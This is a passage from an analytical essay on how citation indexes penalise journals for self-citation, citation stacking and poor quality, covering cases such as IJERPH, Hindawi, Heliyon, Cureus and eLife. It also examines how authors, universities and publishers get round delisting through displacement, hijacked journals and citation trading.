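Following individual journals gives better evidence. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant who specialises in citation statistics, did this in The Scholarly Kitchen for the 16 journals suppressed for self-citation in the 2013 edition. Before suppression, an average of 70% of the citations behind their impact factors came from the journals themselves. The average was 37% in the first year after they returned, 26% in the second and 24% in the third. After three years, only *Law Library Journal*, which had started at 90%, was back at its old level.

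Davis concluded that suppression has a lasting influence. The large fall in self-citation is the best sign that suppression changes what journals do. But the 16 journals still averaged 24%, well above the 2002 median of 9%, and some were probably higher. Davis also measured only self-citation, so a journal that replaced its own citations with those from a partner journal would look reformed.

The main alternative explanation for the fall is regression to the mean. A journal's self-citation share varies from year to year, and in a small journal one editorial with a long reference list can change it a lot. *Activities, Adaptation & Aging*, suppressed in 2024, had published only 17 articles in 2021 and 18 in 2022, and its editor blamed an editorial that introduced the articles in the same issue. Clarivate picks journals in the year when their share is most extreme. Suppose a journal's share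 is usually 40% but happens to reach 55% one year, and Clarivate suppresses it. The next year its share will probably be near 40% again, even if nobody there has changed anything.

A rough calculation shows how much of Davis's result this could explain. If journals' shares in one year are correlated with their shares in the next by a coefficient r, then a group selected at 70%, in a population that averages about 9%, should have an average the next year of

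9 + r × (70 − 9)

For chance alone to bring the average down to 37%, r would have to be about 0.46. That seems low for self-citation, which depends heavily on how specialised a journal is, and specialisation rarely changes from one year to the next. If r were 0.8, chance would bring the average down only to about 58%, and something else would have to explain the other 21 points. This suggests that regression to the mean probably explains only part of the fall, but the estimate is rough because no one has published the value of r for these journals and the 9% is a median from a different year.

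The gradual decline supports the same conclusion. The average kept falling for two more years, as it would if editors were slowly changing their practice. If 2013 had just been an unusual year and editors' habits had stayed the same, the whole fall should have come at once. But habits can also drift without a penalty, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

A better test would compare the suppressed journals with those that narrowly escaped. A journal at 48% and one at 52% in the same year and field should regress by about the same amount, so any extra fall in the latter would be the effect of suppression. Too few journals fall near the threshold in any single year, so a researcher would have to pool many editions. The comparison might also understate the effect, because editors at 48% may be deterred when they see a similar journal suppressed.

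Journals from before 2005, when there was no penalty, could provide another comparison. According to a reader's comment on a later article by Davis, the reports have included self-citation data since the 1970s. A researcher could find journals from that period whose self-citation share passed 50% and measure how quickly it fell. If the shares dropped from 70% to 24% within three years, that would suggest suppression added nothing.

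### How much manipulation is safe?

Journals that Clarivate never suppresses raise the more serious doubt. Clarivate explained in *A Refresher Course on JCR Journal Suppression Policies* (2017) that it keeps its exact thresholds secret "to prevent gaming". But it publishes key figures for each suppressed journal, and Davis, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, used three years of them to infer the thresholds.

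Every journal that had lost its impact factor for self-citation had a self-citation share of at least 50%. Self-citation had also shifted the journal's rank by at least 20% in all but one case, where the shift was 13%. In every suppression for stacking, the donor journal had supplied at least 15% of the recipient's counted citations, and at least 80% of the donor's citations to the recipient had fallen in the two counted years.

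These limits seem to have moved little, despite the change of method in 2020. In Clarivate's lists for 2024 and 2025, the lowest self-citation share is 49%, the lowest donor contribution is 17%, and the lowest concentration in the counted years is 83%. Six of the 16 journals suppressed for self-citation in 2025 had shares between 49% and 52%, while the lowest share in 2024 was 63%. Perhaps more journals now operate close to the limit, or Clarivate has become stricter. We can't tell which from the lists, because they leave out journals just below the limit.

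*Land Degradation & Development* is the best-known journal to have stayed below the suppression threshold. Between 2013 and 2017, its impact factor rose from 1.991 to 9.787, and its rank among soil science journals rose from 10th of 34 to first. Davis attributed the rise to an editor who coerced authors into citing the journal and his own papers. The European Geosciences Union had investigated and documented the abuse in its own journals.

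Clarivate did not suppress *Land Degradation & Development*, explaining that the journal did not meet all the conditions for suppression. That same year, Clarivate celebrated it as one of the world's most influential journals.

Davis's figures for 2015 show why. Self-citations were 33% of the journal's counted citations, well under 50%. Another journal, *Solid Earth*, supplied a further 26%, over the 15% limit for stacking. But only 68% of the citations from *Solid Earth* fell in the two counted years, under the 80% limit.

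Clarivate tested self-citations and citations from *Solid Earth* separately, but both count toward the journal's impact factor. Of every 100 counted citations, 33 came from the journal itself, 26 from *Solid Earth* and 41 from everywhere else. The first two sources together multiplied the impact factor by 100 ÷ 41, or about 2.4. Some of these citations may have been legitimate, but a test of the two sources' combined share, which was 59%, would have flagged the journal.

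Davis objects that such a rule turns an ethical question into an accounting one. He argued that by letting the journal pass, Clarivate made manipulation acceptable "just as long as you don't do too much of it". In the deterrence condition, p is close to zero below the threshold, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter there. An editor who knows the limit can aim for 45% and nearly double the impact factor with almost no risk.

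Editors also compete with each other below the suppression threshold. A reader who managed journals commented under Davis's article that they were looking for ethical ways to increase self-citation, because a competitor with two to three times as much had overtaken them in the rankings. One comment is weak evidence that this is common, but a high threshold does create this pressure. If rivals can safely inflate their figures, an honest journal loses rank by not doing the same.

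There is a reasonable defence of fixed numerical criteria. The reader who recalled the data from the 1970s argued that such criteria treat every journal alike, whereas intent is hard to prove, and that there will be journals on either side of any line Clarivate draws. Publishing the data had not been enough, because few people looked at them. The reader also thought that a few visible penalties make others more careful, much as drivers slow down when they see someone stopped for speeding.

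This is a better reply to the case for judging motives than to the complaint that the threshold is too high. Clarivate could lower the threshold and still apply it uniformly, but it would then suppress more of the specialised journals that have innocent reasons for citing themselves. A lower threshold could instead trigger a human review. According to Davis, Scopus flags journals whose self-citation rate is at least twice that of their peers, and people then decide whether to keep them. Human review doesn't guarantee a different result, since Scopus also considered *Land Degradation & Development* and kept it.

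Ludo Waltman, who works on journal metrics at Leiden University, told Davis that any suppression rule is arbitrary and that metrics producers know too little about individual fields to set one. He would publish figures for every journal, with extra statistics that help readers spot gaming. This would help careful readers, but a promotion committee that looks only at the impact factor would still see the inflated number.

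### The *International Journal of Surgery*

A more recent case shows that Clarivate can act on manipulation without relying on its citation thresholds. The *International Journal of Surgery* had an impact factor of 15.3 for 2022, second among surgery journals behind *JAMA Surgery*. On 12 March 2026 Retraction Watch reported that the journal required authors to cite reporting guidelines, which set out what a paper should include, and that this had inflated its impact factor. The journal is on neither Clarivate's 2024 nor its 2025 list of suppressed journals.

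On 19 March Clarivate put the journal and five others from the same group on hold. By April the publisher, Wolters Kluwer, had dropped some of its contentious requirements on citations and on registering studies. At least part of a citation rule had therefore changed within weeks of its exposure, much faster than the yearly cycle of suppression would allow.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the hold. The news report and Clarivate's decision came a week apart, and the publisher had reason to respond to either. The journals' websites did not appear to mention the hold, so authors who didn't check Clarivate's list could easily have missed it. Clarivate's editors would also have examined the journals' quality more broadly, and the publisher had an interest in showing improvement before the editors decided whether to remove the journals.

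Withdrawing the rule did not remove the citations it had already produced. A bibliometrics expert told Retraction Watch that the rule's effects would not "reverse quickly or easily". Under Clarivate's rules, a journal on hold can still receive an impact factor, with a notice of the hold, if its record for the counted years is complete. Any impact factor the journal received in June 2026 would be based on citations made in 2025, before the publisher changed its requirements. Citations to 2024 and 2025 guidelines in papers published in early 2026 would also count towards the figure due in June 2027, if the journal is still in the index then.

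## What happens to a journal that is removed from the main index?

Removal from Web of Science is harsher than suppression because the journal loses its indexing as well as its impact factor, normally for at least two years.

Clarivate's best-known round of removals came in March 2023. It first announced 50, but 82 journals were missing from the revised list, according to Times Higher Education's *Nineteen Hindawi journals delisted*. Nineteen belonged to Hindawi and two to MDPI.

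### IJERPH and the papers outside its subject

The larger of the two MDPI journals was the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* (IJERPH). It was the world's second-largest open-access journal in 2022, with 17,455 articles, according to Parodi's *Análisis de las consecuencias y del impacto de la desindexación* (2024). IJERPH published 22.5% of that year's Web of Science papers on public, environmental and occupational health.

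On 15 March 2023 Clarivate told MDPI that it had stopped covering IJERPH from 13 February because the journal was publishing papers outside its subject. In *Clarivate Discontinues IJERPH and JRFM Coverage in Web of Science (Update)* (2023), MDPI stressed that the finding had nothing to do with the papers' quality. According to *Rise and fall* in Journalology, a newsletter for journal editors, some papers from that January did have very little to do with the environment or public health.

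MDPI objected that Clarivate had given no warning, had shared no data from its evaluation, and would not index papers published before MDPI knew of the decision. IJERPH was publishing around 60 papers a day, or about 1,800 in the 30 days between the two dates. Their authors had good reason to think the journal was indexed.

MDPI appealed on 31 March, and Clarivate upheld its decision on 15 June. In a notice titled *IJERPH* (2023), MDPI then promised to revise the journal's aims and scope to fit its "organic expansion" and to sort its sections into broader categories. A journal can satisfy a relevance rule by rejecting off-topic papers or by widening its stated scope. MDPI's chief executive, Stefan Tochev, told Petrou that the company had also found ways to make its papers more relevant, but a wider scope would still allow many of the same papers.

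### How much of the fall was the authors' choice?

IJERPH's output dropped within days of Clarivate's message, before the news was public. MDPI journals take about 41 days on average to publish a paper, so a fall in submissions could not have shown up that fast. Tochev told Journalology that MDPI had stopped processing papers, notified authors that the journal was no longer in Web of Science, and let them decide whether to stay. The publisher's own pause therefore largely caused the drop in March.

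Output did not recover after the pause, however. It averaged about 11 papers a day from April to June and fell to about 200 a month by the summer. Journalology inferred from the drop in published papers, from 60 a day to 11, that five of every six authors withdrew when MDPI told them, but MDPI did not release a count of withdrawals. By June most of the papers caught by the pause would have been published or gone elsewhere, so the low output by then must largely reflect a drop in new submissions.

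IJERPH's editors may also have become stricter. According to Parodi, the median time from submission to acceptance rose from 21 days in March to 36 in July, then fell to 27 in December. But the journal reported a rejection rate of 57% for 2023, which is too low for strictness to explain the fall in published papers.

Suppose that authors had kept submitting at the same rate all year, and that from mid-March the editors alone had cut output to 18% of its old level (11 papers a day instead of 60). The year's average acceptance rate would then be

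(2.5 + 9.5 × 0.18) ÷ 12 ≈ 35%

of the rate in the first two and a half months. To get from there to a yearly acceptance rate of 43%, the journal would have had to accept about 123% of its submissions in those early months, which is impossible. Submissions must have fallen a great deal.

MDPI had planned to raise fees at 92 journals on 1 July 2023, including an increase from about €2,564 to €2,820 at IJERPH. By late June it had cancelled the increase only for IJERPH. At the old fee, publishing 1,600 fewer papers a month would cost MDPI about €4.1 million a month, or about €3 million if it waived its average of a quarter of fees.

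### Did the removal hurt MDPI's other journals?

MDPI's other journals also published fewer papers after Clarivate removed IJERPH, though more than 200 of them stayed in the index. Petrou found that their monthly output fell from about 28,500 papers in March to 23,500 in May and 22,500 in August. The drop of about 5,000 papers a month between March and May was three times IJERPH's own, which suggests that authors did not treat the removal as a problem with one title.

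If authors left because they feared that their own journal would be removed next, the removal hurt MDPI far more than the figures for one journal suggest. If MDPI's editors instead became more careful, the removal deterred bad practice in journals that Clarivate had not removed.

In a letter on MDPI's annual report for 2023, Tochev reported that submissions rose that year. This seems to point to stricter editing, because more submissions and fewer published papers would mean more rejections. But a yearly total can hide a fall during the year, especially at a publisher that had been growing by about 35% a year. For example, if authors sent a publisher 100 papers a month in 2022, 120 a month in the first quarter of 2023, and then, after losing confidence, 100 a month for the rest of the year, the total would still rise by 5%, from 1,200 papers to 1,260, even though monthly submissions fell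 by a sixth after the first quarter.

Petrou thinks most of the decline came from authors leaving. The decline was similar in every region, and for both ordinary papers and those in guest-edited special issues (themed collections run by outside editors). At Frontiers, by contrast, output from China fell by half, far more than output from other regions, which is one reason Petrou attributes the fall there to the publisher's own tighter checks.

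This is reasonable evidence, but MDPI's new checks were on relevance, and off-topic papers can come from anywhere, so a relevance check might also reduce output evenly. Petrou's other argument is stronger. MDPI's journals are so alike that an author whose paper did not fit one could easily submit it to another, so stricter rules on scope should have moved papers between MDPI's journals and left the total much the same.

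Some of the fall may have had nothing to do with IJERPH. Frontiers published only 6,600 papers in April 2023, its lowest figure in 26 months, although it had suffered no comparable setback. The news about Hindawi was making authors and publishers wary of special issues. Monthly submission figures from MDPI would help to separate these explanations, but the published data show at most that MDPI's other journals probably lost many papers because of the removal.

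Petrou expects less spillover at Elsevier or Springer Nature, which sell journals under many separate brands. An author who distrusts one brand may not know who owns the others. For a publisher with a single brand, the revenue at risk in the deterrence condition, R, includes some of the revenue from journals that nobody has accused of wrongdoing.

### Hindawi

Paper mills had used special issues to get fabricated and sometimes meaningless articles into Hindawi's journals, a more serious problem than papers outside a journal's subject. Wiley, the American publisher that had bought Hindawi for $298 million in January 2021, paused Hindawi's special issues for three months once it understood the scale of the problem. The pause cost Wiley $9 million in revenue, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems*.

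Wiley told investors about this in early March 2023, and its share price fell by 17%, cutting its market value by about $400 million. Clarivate removed the 19 Hindawi journals later that month. They were 7% of Hindawi's 268 titles but published half of its papers, according to Journalology's *Delisted*.

In December 2023 Wiley reported that Hindawi had contributed to an $18 million decline in revenue and that it expected to lose $35 to $40 million over the financial year. It also decided to drop the Hindawi name and fold the remaining 200 journals into its own list of about 2,000, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using "Hindawi" name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023). By then Hindawi had retracted more than 8,000 articles in a single year, more than all publishers together had retracted in any previous year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for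 retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023).

Most of the damage to the brand seems to have come from the fraud and from Wiley's own response to it, rather than from the removal. Wiley had paused the special issues before Clarivate acted, and expected the pause to reduce its annual revenue by about $30 million. Its later forecast of the loss was only $5 to $10 million higher. The two forecasts may cover different financial years, so the difference is at best a rough guide to the effect of the removal.

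The loss was modest for Wiley as a whole, though a company whose only business was Hindawi might have collapsed. Revenue in Wiley's research division fell 3% to $1,043 million in the 2024 financial year and would have been flat without Hindawi, according to *Wiley Reports Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2024 Results*.

### Heliyon repaired its record and Cureus lost its place

Clarivate has so far removed 85% of the journals it put on hold and re-evaluated. Some of those re-evaluations may predate its 2024 policy of leniency towards publishers that correct their own records, so the risk of removal for such a publisher may be lower today.

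Clarivate put *Heliyon* and *Cureus* on hold in September 2024. Both were mega-journals, which publish thousands of papers a year across many subjects and charge authors for each one. Clarivate reinstated *Heliyon* after 20 months and removed *Cureus* after 13.

*Heliyon* was only put on hold, but its output fell by more than 80%, from more than 17,000 papers in 2024 to 3,168 in 2025, according to Retraction Watch. IJERPH's output fell 88% after it was removed outright. Part of *Heliyon*'s drop came from editors rejecting more papers, because Elsevier was also screening submissions more carefully during the hold.

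*Heliyon* retracted about two dozen papers a year in 2023 and 2024, then 392 in 2025. The audit's total later passed 650. The journal's editorial director and its publishers declined to tell Retraction Watch whether the hold had caused the increase.

Clarivate then indexed everything that *Heliyon* had published during the hold, making the journal eligible for a new impact factor in October 2026. Authors may take longer to return. In a comment on a Retraction Watch report, one researcher said that Elsevier had threatened to retract a paper over references the researcher considered justified, and that the team would never submit to *Heliyon* again, even without the hold. This is only one complaint, but an audit of this size is bound to trouble some authors who did nothing wrong.

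*Cureus* also made changes while it was on hold. It had let outside organisations run "academic channels", sections of the journal whose editors they chose themselves. In May 2024 *Science* and Retraction Watch reported that critics described some of these organisations as paper mills in disguise. *Cureus* closed six channels that November, according to Retraction Watch's *Mega journal Cureus kicks out organizations critics called paper mills* (2024). Clarivate still removed the journal in October 2025.

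Clarivate does not discuss individual cases, so any explanation for the different outcomes is partly guesswork. The scale of *Heliyon*'s clean-up must have helped. The journals also had different faults. Much of *Heliyon*'s problem lay in papers it had already published, which Elsevier could find and retract, whereas Clarivate objected to *Cureus*'s standard for accepting papers, which retractions would not change.

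Authors who published during the holds took the greatest risk. *Heliyon*'s authors eventually got their papers into the index. *Cureus* articles published up to late September 2024 remain in Web of Science, according to Cureus (2025), but those from the following 13 months are not there, even if they were sound.

*Cureus* is still in PubMed. After the removal, Springer Nature launched an agriculture journal under the Cureus brand, according to Retraction Watch's *Researcher claims his case report was stolen by someone else*. Wiley had decided the Hindawi name was not worth keeping, but Springer Nature evidently thinks the Cureus name can still attract authors.

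### eLife lost its impact factor for changing peer review

An index can penalise a journal that nobody accuses of cheating, as the case of the open-access biology journal *eLife* shows. Since 2023, *eLife* has published every paper that its editors send out for review, together with the reviews and a short assessment that rates the strength of the evidence on a scale from "exceptional" to "inadequate". Reviewers can therefore no longer stop a paper from appearing.

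In late 2024, Clarivate stopped indexing new papers from *eLife* while it re-evaluated the journal under its policy on journals that separate publication from approval by peer reviewers. It then offered to index the better-rated papers if *eLife* supplied a feed that left out any rated "incomplete" or "inadequate", according to Retraction Watch's *eLife won't get an impact factor, says Clarivate*. Clarivate found that these papers met all 24 of its quality criteria, but its rules do not allow a partly indexed journal to have an impact factor.

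Clarivate was reasonably concerned that full indexing would include papers that the journal's own reviewers had found inadequate, and that dishonest publishers could exploit the precedent. A paper mill could publish anything, attach an unfavorable review, and still advertise its journal as indexed. If Clarivate had made an exception for *eLife*, it would have had to judge which other publishers deserved the same trust.

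Submissions to *eLife* fell 55%, from 6,396 in 2024 to 2,853 in 2025, according to Rodgers and Pattinson, the journal's chief magazine editor and its executive director. They had been roughly steady for nearly two years under the new model, at about 508 a month from February to December 2023 and 533 a month in 2024, before falling to 238 a month in 2025. This timing suggests that the loss of the impact factor was the main cause. However, because the figures start with the new model, they don't show whether some authors had already left when *eLife* introduced it.

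| Country | Fall in submissions to *eLife*, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18% |
| France | 23% |
| India | about 25% |
| United States | 40% |
| Netherlands | 47% |
| Germany | 52% |
| Spain | 54% |
| Italy | 75% |
| China | 80% |

Authors in all these countries faced the same journal and review model, so the differences probably reflect how their employers and funders judge them. Italy fits this explanation because its national qualification for professors relies partly on counts of articles in approved journals. China fits too, although the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose warnings can drive Chinese authors away from a journal, did not keep them at *eLife* by leaving it on its list of top journals. India is harder to explain, because indexing features more in promotion rules in the Global South, yet Indian submissions fell less than American ones.

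An early update from eLife reported a substantial fall in submissions from China and broadly unchanged trends elsewhere. The full-year figures contradict this. Some authors may have taken months to hear of the change or to finish papers they had already planned to send.

The number of papers that *eLife* sent for review fell by 41%, less than submissions did, because editors chose 35% of submissions, up from 27%. Rodgers and Pattinson conclude that submissions of weaker papers fell more than those of stronger ones. Editors might also have lowered their standards because they had fewer papers to choose from. *eLife*'s ratings of the papers it published stayed about the same, which is evidence against lower standards, but the ratings come from its own editors and reviewers.

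*eLife* could have kept its impact factor by giving up the new model, but it refused. Its editors write in eLife's *Scientific Publishing* that the journal lost its impact factor "for its values, rather than its behaviour", and that they know of no other major international journal to which this has happened. *Cureus*, which openly publishes its acceptance standard, is a similar case, but it had also had trouble with suspected paper mills, whereas *eLife* had no fraud.

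Clarivate's criteria include rules against dishonesty, but they also reflect a view of how a good journal should work, in which reviewers approve a paper before the journal publishes it. Enforcing that view will sometimes penalise experiments as well as abuses. *eLife* had enough support to survive the penalty. It worked with its funders to adjust its budget and staffing, and in 2026 the research foundation Wellcome gave it £2.4 million to build publishing infrastructure. A journal funded only by author fees would have found it much harder to refuse to comply.

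### Why authors leave so quickly

When IJERPH was removed from Web of Science, it lost its impact factor, which had ranked in the top quarter of one of its subject categories. The journal otherwise changed little. It was still in Scopus, charged the same fee and published quickly.

Authors seem to have paid IJERPH largely for its rank. Parodi found that papers the journal published from 2020 to 2022 were cited 23.5% less than the world average for similar papers. Yet the journal published almost five times as many papers as *Frontiers in Public Health*, its nearest rival in the top quarter.

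MDPI also charges more at journals with better indexing. In the first half of 2023, its average fee per paper was €1,098 at journals in neither Scopus nor Web of Science, €1,474 at those in Scopus alone, and €2,125 at those in the Web of Science collections that carried an impact factor ranking. Older and better-known journals are more likely to be in those collections, so the ranking does not account for the whole difference. But MDPI planned to raise fees at nearly all of the ranked journals, and it cancelled the increase at IJERPH after that journal lost its ranking.

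The ranking matters so much because some universities and governments build their lists of approved journals directly from the indexes, according to Retraction Watch. A journal that Clarivate removes disappears from those lists without anyone at the university having to read its papers or decide whether the removal was fair. A warning list such as Beall's, by contrast, has an effect only when someone chooses to act on it.

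Such rules are hard to undo, even for institutions that want to. *eLife* reports that more than 100 funders and research institutions have said they still consider its papers when they judge researchers, but submissions to the journal more than halved. Rodgers and Pattinson say that many departments have not caught up with their institutions' policies. Authors also have to think about employers that have made no such promise and committees that will read their CVs years from now, so a journal with an impact factor is the safer choice.

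Because the gatekeepers act automatically, they also treat very different offences alike. Clarivate does not share the details of its reviews with the index's users, according to its *Editorial policies, category change requests, and appeals process*. A promotion committee that checks the list sees only that the journal is missing, not whether it published thousands of fabricated papers or strayed from its subject.

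## How do excluded journals and their authors get round the exclusion?

If a promotion committee checks only whether a journal is on the list, an author whose journal is delisted can send the next manuscript to another listed journal, however poor. This is displacement, in which the excluded conduct moves to another outlet instead of stopping. Universities, publishers and editors can also shift their conduct elsewhere, and some of these shifts are much easier to measure than others.

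### Authors switch to other journals

Scopus dropped many doubtful journals in 2016. In *Prevalence of Potentially Predatory Publishing in Scopus on the Country Level*, Savina and Sterligov identified 637 suspect journals by matching Beall's list with the Scopus catalogue and adding the journals that Scopus had dropped over "publication concerns". The number of papers in the 252 journals dropped over these concerns fell from nearly 40,000 in 2016 to just over 10,000 in 2017.

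Scopus stops recording a journal's new papers once it drops the journal, even if the journal goes on publishing. The apparent fall of almost three quarters therefore reflects how much Scopus removed, but doesn't show what the authors did next. Meanwhile, output kept rising steadily in the 215 suspect journals that were still in Scopus.

Savina and Sterligov's figures for Kazakhstan allow a rough estimate of how many authors moved to other dubious journals, which they did not measure. In 2011 and 2012 the government began requiring doctoral candidates to publish at least one paper in a journal that was covered by Scopus or had an impact factor. The share of the country's Scopus papers that appeared in suspect journals rose from 17% in 2012 to 49% in 2013.

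| Year | Suspect journals Scopus dropped | Kazakhstan: share of papers in suspect journals | Iraq | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | 49.0% | 20.5% | 13.7% |
| 2014 | 35 | 47.4% | 19.9% | 16.1% |
| 2015 | 27 | 36.0% | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| 2016 | 140 | 41.6% | 28.5% | 15.2% |
| 2017 | – | 18.7% | 14.7% | 6.6% |
| 2018 (to November) | – | 7.9% | 23.5% | 6.3% |

Two of the journals that Scopus dropped in 2014 had published at least 30.5% of Kazakhstan's papers that year. If their authors had all moved to sound journals, the suspect share would have fallen by at least 30.5 percentage points in 2015. It fell by only 11.4 points, which suggests that the other 19.1 points moved to other suspect journals. The displaced share was then about

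(30.5 − 11.4) ÷ 30.5 ≈ 63%

This estimate assumes that the country's total output stayed level. If the authors who did not switch to another suspect journal stopped publishing, the same figures give about 42%. Both estimates could be too high, because the new rule also brought in doctoral candidates who had never used the dropped journals. They could also be too low, because authors may have moved to bad journals that nobody had flagged yet.

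If the rest of the world had behaved like Kazakhstan, between 12,000 and 19,000 of the roughly 30,000 papers a year that left the flagged group after 2016 would have reappeared in other suspect Scopus journals. That is probably an overestimate, since few countries put authors under so much pressure to publish in Scopus.

The 2016 removals seem to have worked better than the earlier ones. The share of Kazakhstan's papers in suspect journals rose again after Scopus dropped 27 journals in 2015, but it collapsed after Scopus dropped 140 in 2016, perhaps because few familiar substitutes were left. Some of the collapse may not be real, because Savina and Sterligov relied on 2016 copies of Beall's list, so a journal that turned bad later would count as sound unless Scopus had already dropped it. Iraq's share halved in 2017 but had risen most of the way back a year later.

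Ukrainian authors switched to other journals after Scopus delisted one they used heavily. Nazarovets (2022), in *Analysis of publications by authors of Ukrainian institutes in Scopus-delisted titles*, counted 678 titles that Scopus removed between 2011 and 2020. Ukrainian authors had published 6,902 papers in them, 6% of the country's total, and almost one author in five had contributed to at least one. *Actual Problems of Economics* had the most, with 1,675 papers. Scopus stopped indexing it in 2017, and the number of Ukrainian papers in delisted titles dropped suddenly that year. The number then rose sharply in other titles where Ukrainians had seldom or never published, and Scopus later removed those titles too.

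Nazarovets could see a switch only when Scopus caught the second journal too. Authors who moved to sound journals, or to bad ones that Scopus has not caught, are missing from the data. So the study shows that displacement happened but not how common it was. Politics may also explain some of the movement, because many Ukrainians stopped publishing in Russian journals after Russia occupied Crimea in 2014 and had to find new outlets quickly.

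Some authors pay a broker to do the switching. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, used archived web pages to reconstruct the list of journals in which one such business, ARDA, guaranteed publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. In May 2021 ARDA removed a group of journals that Scopus had recently dropped and then added new ones, a practice Richardson and colleagues call "journal hopping". In five of the journals they examined closely, between 34% and 98.7% of the articles had nothing to do with the journal's subject, such as an article about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care.

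Their data also help estimate p, the chance that a list-keeper catches an offender, which the first section could not do. Of the 39 Scopus journals that ARDA listed in 2020, Scopus had dropped 13 by early 2024, compared with 0.5% of all Scopus journals. Losing a third in a little under four years is about 10% a year. These journals appeared on a public website that promised publication, so the chance is probably lower for a journal whose arrangements are private. When Scopus does catch a journal, the journal bears the penalty and the broker replaces it with another.

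### Universities change their mix

Universities also gain from publications, because rankings reward them. *Gaming the Metrics* (Meho, 2025) studied 18 universities in India, Saudi Arabia, Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates whose output had grown very fast while their researchers had become much less likely to be a paper's first author, usually the person who led the work. Between 2018–2019 and 2023–2024, 16 of the 18 reduced the share of their articles in journals that Scopus or Web of Science had removed for ethical or quality violations by June 2025. The share fell from over 75% at both India's KL University and the Saveetha Institute of Medical and Technical Sciences to 15% and 8% respectively.

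Part of this fall is mechanical. The indexes have had about six years to catch the bad journals of 2018–2019, but only a year or two to catch those of 2023–2024. A journal that Scopus will remove in 2028 still counts as sound. Worldwide, 555 journals that Scopus covered in 2018–2019 were later removed, but only 209 of those it covered in 2023–2024 have been so far. The number of articles in them fell from 193,408 to 125,465 while total research output grew by about 28%, so their share of the world's articles changed by a factor of

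(125,465 ÷ 193,408) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.51

A university that followed the worldwide trend would therefore have seen its share halve. The median Saudi university in the group did no better, falling from 11% to 6%. KL and Saveetha cut their shares by far more, but this is still weak evidence of reform, because many of the journals they had relied on were no longer indexed and their researchers could not have kept earning credit there.

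The share of KL's papers in delisted journals fell from 75% in the first period to 15% in the second, but its total output rose from 625 papers to 3,823. The number in delisted journals therefore went from about 470 to about 570, so the university may have used them as much as ever while publishing more elsewhere. At Saveetha the number did fall, from about 2,300 to about 830. But Saveetha's retractions rose from one for 2018–2019 to 154 for 2022–2023, far faster than its output, which suggests that some of the bad work had moved to journals that were still indexed.

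The group also remained among the heaviest users of delisted journals, with 15 of the 50 universities that had the highest shares in the world in 2023–2024. King Saud University published 986 articles in them, the second-highest number of any university. At the Lebanese American University, one of the two exceptions to the general fall, the share nearly quadrupled.

Universities lose little when an index drops a journal, because the articles already indexed usually still count. Meho found that articles in delisted journals make up 1% of the world's most highly cited articles, enough to affect some rankings of researchers and institutions.

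### Publishers return under another name

A delisted publisher can start a new journal and sometimes get it onto an approved list. In July 2024 Scopus accepted *Science of Law*, a journal whose listed editors do not appear in the directories of the American universities they supposedly work for, according to Retraction Watch's *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board*. After Retraction Watch asked about the journal, Elsevier, which owns Scopus, said it would remove it.

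It can be easier to take over a journal that is already on the list. Some predatory publishers buy respectable titles and then lower the standards, as Orduña-Malea (2025) notes in *Fake scientific journals are here to stay*. Others create a hijacked journal, a counterfeit website that copies a real journal's title, registration number and appearance. They then collect fees, typically about €500 to €2,000, from authors who think they are dealing with the original.

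Hijackers prefer journals with no website, since authors then have no real site to compare the copy with. They also register web addresses that real journals have let lapse, or addresses that differ from the real one by a few letters. They fill the site with invented or plagiarised articles to make the journal look active. Some have written to Scopus posing as the real editors and persuaded it to link to the counterfeit site.

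Anna Abalkina, a researcher at the Freie Universität Berlin, has tracked these sites since 2020. In *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus* (2024), she identified 67 that had got into the database since 2013. In 33 cases Scopus had indexed the counterfeit's articles under the real journal's name, in 23 it had linked to the counterfeit site, and in 11 it had done both. In September 2023, 41 of the 67 were still corrupting its records. Scopus deleted all its links to journal homepages that December, which closed one of the two routes, but Abalkina found new articles from counterfeits in the database afterwards.

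Since May 2022 she and Retraction Watch have published a warning list, the Hijacked Journal Checker. It began with just over 100 entries and had more than 450 in 2026, according to Retraction Watch. Sites that have closed stay on the list, so the total includes hijackings that are no longer active. Some of the growth must come from people reporting hijackings more often.

Abalkina told Retraction Watch that hijackers typically run a site until someone exposes it, then abandon the address. Different networks have cloned the *Seybold Journal* five times. Abalkina estimates that some hijackers whose articles reach Scopus could earn more than $1 million within several months. Hijacking is a way round an approved list, but most of these sites have anonymous owners, so nobody can say how many belong to publishers that an index had removed.

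Publishers can also invent the credentials a list would have given them. CTSNet's *The shocking story of fake journal impact factors and bogus journals* describes the August 2013 discovery of five companies that claimed to calculate impact factors. Savina and Sterligov mention a "Global Impact Factor" that suspect journals display on their websites. A December 2026 headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* put the number of journals with dubious impact factors at 20,000, nearly as many as Clarivate's own 2026 edition covers. Some journals claim to be in an index that does not cover them. These tricks fool authors, and committees that take a CV on trust, but not anyone who looks the journal up in Clarivate's or Elsevier's own list.

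### Do citation manipulators change their method?

An editor whose journal loses its impact factor for self-citation might arrange for a partner journal to supply the citations instead, a practice called citation stacking. If many editors did this, Clarivate should suppress more journals for stacking and fewer for self-citation. In 2025 the opposite happened, although the counts exclude any journal that switched to stacking and stayed below Clarivate's thresholds.

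The best evidence would come from following individual journals. For the 16 suppressed journals that Davis followed, a researcher could compare the share of citations that came from each journal's five largest donors before and after the penalty. If that share rose as self-citation fell, some of the apparent reform would be displacement. No available study has made this comparison.

Bought or traded citations are even harder to trace. *Metrics to Detect Small-Scale and Large-Scale Citation Orchestration* (2024) concludes that there are strong hints that many researchers with very high citation scores arranged some of their citations. Meho's universities seem to do something similar on a larger scale. On average, each had 17 institutions that supplied at least 1% of the citations to its most highly cited papers, and more than half of those institutions were other universities in the group.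 At the comparison universities, including MIT and Princeton, nearly all such citations came from leading institutions. Self-citation was only a little higher in the group, at a median of 6%, compared with 3.5% to 4% elsewhere, so checking self-citation alone would have missed most of the pattern.

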